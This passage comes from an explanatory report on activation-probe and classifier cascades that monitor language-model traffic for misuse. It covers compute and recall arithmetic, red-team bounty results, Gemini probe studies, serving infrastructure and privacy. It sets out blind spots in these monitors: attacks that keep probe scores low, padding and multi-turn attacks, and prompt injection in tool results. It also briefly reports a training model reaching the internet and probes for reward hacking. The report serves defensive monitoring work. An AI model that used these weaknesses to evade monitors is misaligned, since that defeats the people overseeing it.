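If $c_2$ is 1, the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything is 1. If the first stage is a text classifier a third as large and escalates 10% of exchanges, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. If a probe replaces the small text classifier, $c_1$ is close to zero. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, so its cascade uses about 0.055, roughly eight times less.

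A cascade of two text classifiers always uses at least as much compute as its first stage. In this example, compute would stay above 0.33 even if the first stage escalated nothing. With a probe as the first stage, nearly all the compute goes to escalated exchanges, so halving the escalated share almost halves the total.

The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are as long as the others. If they were twice as long on average, the result for the probe cascade would be 0.11 instead of 0.055. A provider whose users run long tasks with AI agents should therefore measure the escalated share in tokens.

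A less accurate probe has to escalate more traffic. McKenzie and colleagues suggested a false-positive rate of 20–40% for their probe. On mostly harmless traffic, a cascade that escalated everything the probe flagged would cost at least 20–40% as much as running the text classifier on everything. It would therefore reduce the cost by a factor of about 2.5 to 5 at most.

### What the first stage misses for good

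A harmful exchange has to pass both thresholds before the system blocks it. The recall of the cascade is therefore a product:

$$R = R_1 \times R_{2|1}$$

$R_1$ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and $R_{2|1}$ is the share of those that the second stage blocks. If the probe escalates 98% and the second stage blocks 95% of them, the overall recall is 93.1%. Even a perfect second stage would raise it only to 98%.

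The escalation threshold should be low, because an unnecessary escalation uses some compute but does not by itself lead to a refusal. The first stage can therefore raise many more false alarms than a monitor that blocks directly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account of the work, compares an escalation to referring a customer to a manager.

False positive rates multiply across the two stages, as recall does, which helps the provider. In a million exchanges from Anthropic's test, the probe would have escalated about 55,000 and the full system would have flagged about 500, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. A harmless exchange has to pass both thresholds to cause a false alarm, so the provider can set the blocking threshold lower than it could for the text classifier alone. This can catch some harmful exchanges that the text classifier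 would otherwise have missed.

Combining a probe with a text classifier doesn't help with an attack that keeps the probe's score low throughout the exchange. The probe never escalates the attack, so it doesn't appear in the text classifier's records either. A provider can look for missed cases by running the text classifier on a random sample of the traffic that the probe did not escalate, although a small sample will contain few attacks or none.

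### Why the errors have to differ

Averaging two scores helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose that the errors in the two scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. With equal weights, the variance of the error in the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

If the two classifiers' errors are identical, their correlation $\rho$ is 1 and averaging the scores does not reduce the variance. The variance falls by 5% when $\rho$ is 0.9 and by 35% when it is 0.3. A second text classifier trained on the same data may therefore add little even if it is accurate, and a less accurate classifier can add more if it fails on different exchanges.

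Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested pairwise combinations of the three classifiers from their comparison: the probe, the text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller text classifier. They used the same attacks and the same refusal rate on WildChat as before.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest improvement, although it takes more compute than adding the probe to the Haiku classifier, because the probe needs almost none.

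The probe also ranks the attacks differently from the text classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. This fits the explanation that their errors differ but does not prove it, because the rankings cover every attack, not just those a classifier got wrong. The drop in successful attacks is more direct evidence.

Anthropic chose the weight $\alpha$ for each pair using the same attacks on which it reported the results, which slightly favours the combinations. But equal weights were nearly as good for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so this probably explains little of the gain. The best weights also depend on how much each classifier's raw scores vary. A classifier whose scores varied twice as much as the other's would have more influence even with equal weights, so another provider should not copy Anthropic's weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

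It is unclear what the probe detects that the text classifiers miss. The probe uses the activations of a different model from either text classifier, and this difference alone may lead it to make different errors. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The comparison could not test that argument because the attackers had not been trying to get past this probe.

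In another experiment, the researchers ran the Haiku classifier only when the probe's score exceeded a threshold, and then averaged the two scores. This cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the compute. By the compute formula, the probe escalated about 1% of exchanges. In this case, the benefit of combining the scores outweighed the loss from attacks that the probe never escalated.

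### From one classifier to the production system

Anthropic reached its production design in three steps. It first replaced separate classifiers for requests and replies with a single exchange classifier. It then built a cascade by putting a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. Finally, it replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe and combined the probe's score with that of the larger classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the system protects.

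| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.51 |

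The final system uses 43 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues round to 40, and 7.9 times less than the cascade of text classifiers. The compute formula gives the same factor with an assumed escalation rate of 10%, so the published figures imply a rate close to that.

Only part of the 40-fold saving comes from the probe. Replacing the single exchange classifier with the cascade of text classifiers cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but by the formula a cascade with these proportions would cut it by a factor of only about 2.3. Anthropic had also updated the classifiers and made them more efficient to run. A provider already running the Haiku classifier on all traffic could expect to cut compute by a factor of about 18 by adding the probe, if the probe escalated 5.5% of that traffic.

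Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is plausible given the other figures, since the first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

The paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues has two sets of headline figures because its abstract changed. The earlier abstract gives a 5.4-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 attack queries. Those figures are for the cascade of two text classifiers, when the probe was still a separate experiment. The final abstract, for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, gives figures for the system with the probe: a 40-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

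The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without affecting what users received. In the study, it is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, so it may include some harmful ones. Anthropic's shorter account describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

That account also reports 87% fewer refusals than with the original classifiers, based on comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues had measured. The reduction is about 32% when compared with the 0.073% that Anthropic measured for the older design on production traffic. The final system refuses about 140 more queries per million than the cascade of text classifiers did. Anthropic measured the other systems' rates in the first week after each went into use, so some of these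 differences may come from changes in the traffic.

### What the attackers achieved

To test the protection, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get the model to answer eight questions about harmful subjects. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a serious vulnerability.

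The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

One success is too few to compare the new system precisely with the others. At the rate measured for the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, attackers would have a 48% chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no better than the cascade. At the rate for the oldest design, they would find an average of 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The results therefore suggest an improvement over the oldest design, but they cannot show that the probe improved on the earlier cascade.

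The test conditions also changed for the last two systems. Anthropic replaced four of the questions and gave the attackers sample questions with the scoring criteria, which should have made their attacks more effective. It also stopped charging API credits for attempts, which may have led people to try more often with less thought and so lowered the success rate per attempt.

Anthropic reduced the compute about eightfold by replacing the first text classifier with a probe, with no obvious loss of protection across a large number of attempts.

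Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report that their testing exposed bugs in the surrounding software that could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked properly. A cascade depends on this software to pass the right exchange to the second stage and act on the result, so the provider has to test the complete system.

### Use on later Claude models

Anthropic has continued to use probes on newer models. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probe classifiers that monitor that model for cyber misuse. Anthropic also restricted access to the model to vetted partners. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safeguards.)

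Anthropic added a blocking stage for general release. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes Fable 5's cyber safeguards as a probe that screens all traffic and a text classifier that reads what the probe flags. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Fable 5 also has classifiers for other subjects, including biology, but the card describes the two-stage design only for cybersecurity.

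When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the app tells the user which model answered. A false alarm therefore inconveniences the user less than if the request were refused outright. Anthropic says it prioritized catching misuse so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and that it would work on precision afterwards.

On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The detection rate over whole tasks doesn't show how early each attempt is caught, so a provider also needs to know how much harmful work the model can complete before it is flagged.

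The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards and got answers to individual harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. Its tests were still under way when Anthropic released the model.

In a public competition with about 100,000 attempts, participants completed two individual tasks but found no method that worked on most or all of the tasks. They attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same text classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data as Fable 5's probe. The result may not apply exactly to Fable 5, because the two probes read different models' activations. In a private competition on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants in both competitions had no API access, so they could not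 run highly automated attacks.

Anthropic also used an AI agent to attack its models. The agent completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from combining a probe with a text classifier, because Anthropic also wants the safeguards to block different things. Fable 5's safeguards block many activities that have both defensive and offensive uses.

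The security company NeuralTrust describes the same arrangement of a probe followed by a text classifier for Claude Opus 5, released in July. That model's safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same work on compiled programs. How often users are refused therefore depends on the provider's policy on what to allow as well as the design of the cascade.

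Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1 also allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber abilities. They also still block some harmless work.

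## How is a monitor built into an API, and who can run one?

Anthropic can run a probe on Claude because it also runs Claude. Most businesses use such models through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive text, while the activations stay on the provider's servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever hosts the model can read its activations.

### Who has access

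A customer of a closed API can still check the traffic with a text classifier. It can also run the text through a small open model and probe that model's activations, as Goodfire did for Rakuten. This works for things the small model can recognise, such as phone numbers, but not for a request in a cipher that only the larger, closed model can decode.

Open weights give more people access in principle, but large models need expensive hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, take up more than 1.4 terabytes, and the hosting company Baseten runs it on systems that link 72 graphics processors. Most businesses will therefore rent the model from a host. They will receive only text, as with a closed API, unless the host also passes on the monitor's scores.

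Several companies have read Kimi K3's activations. Fireworks AI, another host, fitted a tool that lists the words most strongly associated with each activation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating by Kimi K3 and two other open models.

Hosts have a reason to add their own monitors. NIST reports that in tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. But a host's monitor covers only that host's traffic, so an attacker can move to a host without a monitor, or run the weights privately if they can afford the hardware.

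### Goodfire's monitoring services

Goodfire launched a service called Ember in December 2024, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. Ember gave outside developers access to SAE features in models that Goodfire hosted, including Llama 3.3 70B. They could strengthen or weaken a feature to change a model's behaviour, or use features to classify text.

It is unclear whether Ember still runs. The profile calls it Goodfire's flagship product, but by September 2026 Goodfire's website listed a different product, Silico. Developers can also get feature activations for Llama 3.3 70B from Goodfire's SAE on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring SAEs. This is enough to try out features on sample prompts, but a monitor for live traffic has to run alongside the model that serves it.

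Goodfire's newer monitoring service, from October 2026, runs on Baseten and was tested on Kimi K3. According to press summaries, it caught 94% of bad sessions with 8.7% false alarms; later summaries give 93% and 5.5%. Both pairs are the vendor's own figures, and it is unclear which test each comes from. The difference could come from different test data or a higher threshold, so it is not evidence that the monitor improved. At either false-alarm rate, the service would be better suited to escalating sessions than to cutting them off.

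### Where the activations are copied out

Reading activations is easy in a research script but harder on a server that handles many users at once. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire did this to train an SAE on finished texts, but building a live monitor involves most of the same problems.

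The model was too large for one graphics processor, so Goodfire split it across eight. While computing a layer, each processor has only part of the result. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the feed-forward part added its contribution. By then the partial results had been merged, so a monitor can read the complete vector from any one of the processors.

To use the hardware fully, the server also joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and splits long prompts into chunks. The monitoring software therefore has to track which request each token belongs to and its position in the text. If it gets this wrong, it could add one user's score to another user's conversation.

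Pausing the model to move the vectors to ordinary memory would slow it down, so Goodfire first copied them to a reserved area on the graphics processor, and a separate process moved them from there. Recording a single layer for 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. A live monitor can avoid most of this transfer by computing the probe's score on the graphics processor and sending out only the score. At four bytes per score, 3 billion tokens would need 12 gigabytes.

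Monitoring replies as the model writes them is also difficult. To save time, the server often replays a fixed, recorded sequence of operations, and it is hard to insert a conditional copying step into that sequence. Goodfire did not use these recordings because it needed only finished texts. A provider that monitors replies has to build the probe into the recorded sequence or accept slower generation.

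### How many tokens to hold back

Most chat services stream a reply, showing each word soon after the model produces it. The probe always lags slightly behind the reply, because the model computes a token's activation only when it processes that token to produce the next one. Rules that average over several tokens add to the delay.

Suppose a monitor uses a rolling mean over 16 tokens with a threshold of 0. Harmless tokens score −2, and then a harmful passage begins in which every token scores +6. After four harmful tokens the mean is exactly 0, and after five it is +0.5, which raises the alarm. A provider that always holds back the latest five tokens can stop the reply before the user sees any of the passage. If the model produces a token every 30 milliseconds, the text starts 0.15 seconds later and then arrives at its normal speed.

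Weaker evidence needs a longer buffer. If the harmful tokens scored only +1, the alarm would come after 11 of them, and a five-token buffer would already have released six. Some harm only becomes clear over hundreds of tokens. Holding back that much text would defeat the purpose of streaming, so the provider has to accept that users will sometimes see the start of a harmful reply.

A cascade needs extra time for its text classifier. Even if that takes half a second, the provider can hold back five tokens as usual and pause the stream only when the probe escalates, so other users won't notice the second stage.

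For AI agents, the provider should also make the software wait for the monitor's result before carrying out the agent's instruction. The provider can cut off a half-finished reply, but it cannot recall an email that the agent has already sent.

### Why cached prompts need cached scores

Many requests begin with text that the model has already processed, such as a company's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. To save compute, servers often cache the intermediate results from the model's attention part instead of processing this text again. The model then produces no new activations for the probe to read on the cached tokens.

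For example, suppose a user's suspicious request reaches a maximum score of +6, enough to escalate the conversation but not to block it. The user's next message is "go on", and its tokens score −2. If the monitor resets with each message, it reports −2. The new tokens can draw on the earlier request through attention, but the probe may not detect its influence.

The provider can solve this by saving the monitor's running score, and any recent token scores the monitor still needs, with the cached results. These scores are valid only for the probe that computed them, so when the provider installs a new probe, it has to discard them and process the cached text again.

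### What happens after an alarm

How quickly the monitor must produce a result depends on how the provider will use that result. The times in this table are rough guides.

| Response | Time available for the verdict |
|---|---|
| Block the reply or action | A fraction of a second |
| Escalate to a text classifier | About a second, with the reply paused |
| Alert a member of staff | Minutes |
| Log the score for later analysis | Hours or days |
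| Review the account | Days or weeks |

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a configuration fault. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began to review the alert three minutes later. Staff could therefore investigate while the run was still under way, but a review that starts this long after the event would be too late to stop a user from reading a harmful reply.

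A provider can accept more false alarms for logging and account review than for blocking, because those alarms do not interrupt anyone. Logging and account review can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, but both require the provider to keep records about its users.

### Written rules that organisations could share

A probe's weights are useless for a different model, and nobody can tell from reading them what the probe will flag. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, propose a monitor whose policy is written in plain rules. It first detects 23 simple "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, discussing tax or telling someone to click on something. The rules then combine these elements. The rule for phishing messages, for example, is

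$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click or enter} \vee \text{provide or give} \vee \text{personal information})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or".

To train the monitor to detect an element, the researchers collect about 300 short texts that express it. They ask the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and record the attention outputs of several layers. They then train a small neural network on these recordings to identify which elements are present at each token. In the experiments, once an element appeared, they counted it as present for the rest of the conversation.

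The texts and rules contain no activations, so organisations can exchange them even if they use different models. Each organisation has to run the texts through its own model and train its own detector. After that, it can change a rule without retraining the detector, as long as the rule uses only elements the detector was trained to detect.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system on nine kinds of misuse, including tax scams and racist content, mainly with the open model Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1 wrote both the harmful conversations and similar harmless ones. The system's average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse. The rules flagged at most 2% of the harmless conversations in any category, while the classifier flagged 7% on average and 35% in the phishing category.

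On ordinary conversations the result was reversed. In a sample from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues, the rules flagged 8.8% and the direct classifier flagged about 3%. In a sample of everyday dialogues, the rules flagged 0.8% and the classifier flagged none. This may be partly because elements accumulate over a conversation. If a user asks for a birthday card and later asks how to print it, the model creates content and then tells the user to click on "Print", which is enough to satisfy the phishing rule. Keeping elements for a shorter time would prevent some of these false alarms.

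The long memory helps against padding. When the researchers mixed harmless text into the harmful conversations, a judge based on GPT-4 went from detecting 96% of the tax scams to detecting none, while the rules still caught 86%. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the padding was designed to mislead a judge that reads text. The researchers did not test scams that avoided the elements the rules depend on.

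Running the detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B needed per token, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. All the models tested were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers hope for an open collection of detection rules, like those security teams share for malware and network attacks, but SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* says the system is still a research project.

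### What outsiders can check

A customer can test a closed provider's safeguards only by sending prompts and looking at the replies. If the service refuses, the cause could be an activation probe, a text classifier or the model's own training. A monitor that only logs its scores leaves no sign in the replies.

Low false-positive rates also take a lot of work to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a customer would have to send about 6,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms. The prompts would also need to resemble the customer's real traffic, because a monitor will make different mistakes on a bank's prompts than on a biology laboratory's.

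Published research doesn't fill this gap. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the misuse probes now used in Gemini, but outsiders cannot check how closely those probes match the ones in the study.

An auditor could learn much more with the provider's help. The provider could run a fixed version of the monitor on previously unseen test prompts and hand over every score, which would measure the probe separately from the other safeguards. To prove that the same probe runs on live traffic with the same threshold, the auditor would also need access to the serving system or records that the provider cannot alter afterwards.

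Open weights make it easier to check a host's monitor. If the host gives an auditor its probe, the auditor can run the same texts through its own copy of the model and should get nearly the same scores. Publishing the probe would let everyone do this, but attackers could then search for wordings that score low. Written rules are safer to publish and easier to read than a probe, but even a good rule is of little use if the detector misses the elements the rule refers to.

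### Stored activations and privacy

A provider can block a reply without storing anything, because it can discard each activation once the probe has scored it. To find misuse that extends over several sessions, however, it needs to keep some data. Anthropic offered businesses zero data retention, analysing their prompts and replies without storing them. It ended this for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and now keeps the data for 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many tasks and accounts. The use of a stolen password is also hard to notice when requests are examined one at a time.

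Many banks and other regulated firms could not accept this. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems still search them for misuse, but alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee reads them. The customer needs staff to handle the alerts. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not said how long a period the automated search covers, so customers cannot judge how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection.

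The arrangement concerns logs of activity, but activations would need at least as much protection, because removing the text and keeping the activations does not make a conversation anonymous. The tool that Fireworks AI fitted to Kimi K3 turns activations into lists of related words. Someone who holds stored activations can also train new probes on them later. For instance, if a provider collected activations to detect cyberattacks, a new probe could use them to find users who mentioned an illness.

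Providers usually have little reason to store activations. At 11 kilobytes per token, activations take up thousands of times more space than the text, and a provider that has kept the text can recompute them to try a new probe. A provider that isn't allowed to keep the text could store only the scores. These reveal much less, but a high score for "biological weapons" next to a customer's name is still sensitive, and without the text neither the provider nor the customer can check whether the alarm was justified.

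Customers should therefore ask what a promise of zero retention covers. Baseten, for example, says that its service on Microsoft's Foundry platform, which includes Kimi K3, stores no prompts or responses. A customer who also wants monitoring would need to know whether the service stores activations or scores, and who can see them.

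## Do monitors stay accurate when the traffic or the model changes?

A monitor can lose accuracy because users send texts unlike its training examples (distribution shift), or because the provider changes the model and the same text then produces different activations. In Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini, one probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones. A different design solved most of that problem, but it still missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns. There is less evidence on changes to the model. In small models, existing probes mostly kept working after further training, and newly trained ones recovered most of the lost accuracy, but training a model directly against a probe could ruin that probe.

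### How Google DeepMind tested its probes

In their January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the user's input, not the reply. Cyber misuse is hard to monitor because attack requests resemble questions from people who defend computer systems and look somewhat like ordinary programming questions.

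The training texts were nearly all short, and the researchers deliberately chose test texts that differed from them. Even the ordinary harmless prompts in the test set came from a different Google product than those used in training. The researchers set thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to programming, then tested on programming prompts.

The very long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make the harmful ones, the researchers placed an attack request before, after or between large amounts of public code. They discarded 1,711 of 2,147 such prompts because the same attack requests appeared in the short prompts used for training.

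The multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several messages. The researchers matched them with security conversations that developed similarly but stayed harmless. They also included short hard negatives, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened.

| Classifier | Attacks missed, very long prompts | Attacks missed, several turns | Harmless very long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Total weighted error |
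|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
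| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 2.04% |

### Very long prompts

The mean probe and the attention probe failed on long prompts because harmless code in the prompt diluted the score of the harmful request. The moving average avoided this problem and missed only 1.73% of the attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts, which is too many for any provider to accept.

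Training on long prompts reduced the share of attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, but took 22 times the resources. The selected rolling-window probe, trained only on short texts, came close. It missed 3.03% of the attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts.

The selected probe also missed fewer long attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a prompted judge, but the counts are small. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, of which the probe would have missed 7 and Flash 14.

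The rolling window helps only because the test prompts are much longer than the training prompts. On public classification tasks where the training and test data were of the same kind, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling-window probe had 0.979. A developer who compares designs on data like the training set could therefore choose the attention probe and discover only after deployment that it does worse on long prompts.

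The same applies to the choice among the 100 copies of each design. The copy with the best validation result often did much worse on the test data than another copy. The researchers suspect that a better mix of validation data would have helped them choose a copy that performed closer to the best one.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score, to search for new probe designs. It generated and tested about 2,500 designs, and the best had a total error of 2.53%, about the same as the rolling-window probe. The best design's weights were trained on short texts, but the search used some long prompts to evaluate designs, so long prompts had already influenced which design was chosen.

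### Several turns, hard negatives and jailbreaks

None of the probes handled multi-turn attacks well. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them and Flash missed 13.51%. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41%, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. Training on long texts hardly helped, since the attention probe trained that way still missed 29.34%. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks. More examples might help, but the study did not test this.

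Flash's advantage on multi-turn attacks came with more false alarms. It flagged 19.67% of the harmless security conversations and 14.09% of the short hard negatives, compared with 11.48% and 6.71% for the selected probe. A probe produces a score, so its developer can trade misses for false alarms by moving the threshold, whereas Flash returned only a verdict. Eight other sets of instructions also changed the balance between misses and false alarms, but none reduced both.

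The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.74%. Kramár and colleagues write that every method missed at least 1%, although their main table includes a probe that missed 0.8% and flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe missed 42% of a second set of disguised attacks, made for the study, and Flash missed 21%. The researchers conclude that all their classifiers, including the language models, are far from robust to attackers.

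### Did a probe beat the language models?

In the study's main table, one version of the rolling-window probe has a total error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contradicts the study's text, which says that this version outperforms all the language models.

The total uses the same weights as the researchers' choice of threshold. The published totals fit a formula that first averages the error rates for ordinary prompts, hard negatives and missed attacks separately:

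$$E = \frac{50\,\bar E_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,\bar E_{\text{hard}} + 5\,\bar E_{\text{missed}}}{57}$$

For Flash, the three averages are 0.5%, 16.88% and 11.51%, which give a total error of 2.04%. A monitor can therefore have a total error of about 2% and still miss more than a tenth of the attacks.

With the original weight of 1 for missed attacks, reported in an appendix, the selected probe has a total error of 0.88%, lower than Gemini Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%). The version that the text highlights has an error of 0.95%, which is better than Flash but not Pro. Whether a probe beats Gemini thus depends on how heavily the provider weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

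The error bars are also wide, and most of them overlap. For the probes, they show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 copies and picked the best. For Flash, they show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. The evidence that the selected probe beats the older designs is much stronger, since it did so in more than 99% of simulated repetitions. It beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%, so there is no clear winner among the new designs.

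The results support the study's more cautious claim that its best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro. Comparable performance is enough to make the probes useful because they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model. Their cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score $z$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } z \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < z < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } z \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

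In Anthropic's system, a high probe score always leads to a second check. In this system, the probe can flag a prompt without one, and the language model classifies only prompts with intermediate scores, where the probe is uncertain.

To find the thresholds, the researchers start with Flash classifying every prompt. They then reassign the prompts with the most extreme scores to the probe, at each step choosing the high or low end of the scale, whichever adds less error per Flash call avoided. This sometimes reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than Flash alone.

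The best combination passed about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower total error than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting, and the study does not explain the difference. According to the introduction, a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That would mean passing on about 2% of prompts, so it probably describes a different point on the curve.

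The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The researchers used the test data both to draw the curve and to find its lowest point, which slightly favours the cascade, and they warn that most points on the curve have overlapping error bars. Using Pro instead of Flash as the second stage gave worse results at every cost level.

The share of uncertain prompts also depends on the traffic. The test sets contained many attacks and hard negatives, while most live traffic is harmless, so a provider has to measure this share on its own traffic. If users start sending a new kind of prompt that falls between the two thresholds more often, the cascade will use more compute even if its verdicts remain correct.

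According to the study, its findings informed the misuse probes now deployed in Gemini, but the published error rates were measured on the test sets, not on the deployed system.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

After a change in traffic, a probe may still rank prompts well but produce far more false alarms than intended at its threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on an AI agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. Just after the agent read a tool result containing an attacker's hidden instructions, the probes had to predict whether it would carry them out.

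Gao set thresholds to limit false alarms to at most 10% of cases, but two of the monitors raised them in 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases. Gao considers the test too small for firm conclusions because the agent followed the attacker in 38 cases, fewer than the 40 the plan required.

Setting a new threshold takes harmless examples from the new traffic. Suppose a threshold is just above the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. If its true false-positive rate were $\alpha$, the chance that all $m$ cases stayed below it would be $(1-\alpha)^m$. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the provider needs

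$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 cases for a false-positive rate of 5%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to confirm even a 10% rate, so the procedure did not set a threshold. A large provider can easily collect 3,000 harmless prompts, but a customer with a specialised application may not be able to. Repeated attempts at the same task do not count as independent cases.

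### What a change in the model does to a probe

A probe's weights correspond to directions in one model's activation space. Two models can behave similarly and still represent the same concept along unrelated directions, so a model trained from scratch needs a new probe. If the new model's activations have a different width, the old probe cannot run on them.

Fine-tuning and quantisation change an existing model, so the old probe may still work. A customer fine-tunes a model by training it further on examples of its own. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, which introduces rounding errors. If either changes a token's activation from $h$ to $h + \Delta$, the probe's score becomes

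$$z' = w \cdot (h + \Delta) + b = z + w \cdot \Delta$$

The toy probe from the first section, with weights $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and the constant −2, gave the harmless question about paint a score of −1.8 and the one about chemicals +1.6. If fine-tuning adds $(1.5, 0, 1.5)$ to every activation, both scores rise by 2.1. The paint question now scores +0.3, which is above a threshold of 0, but the chemicals question still scores higher. The AUROC hasn't changed, and a higher threshold separates the two questions again.

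If fine-tuning changes the activations of harmful and harmless texts differently, it can change the order of their scores. If that happens, no threshold restores the old accuracy, and the developer has to fit new weights. But a change at right angles to $w$, however large, does not affect the score.

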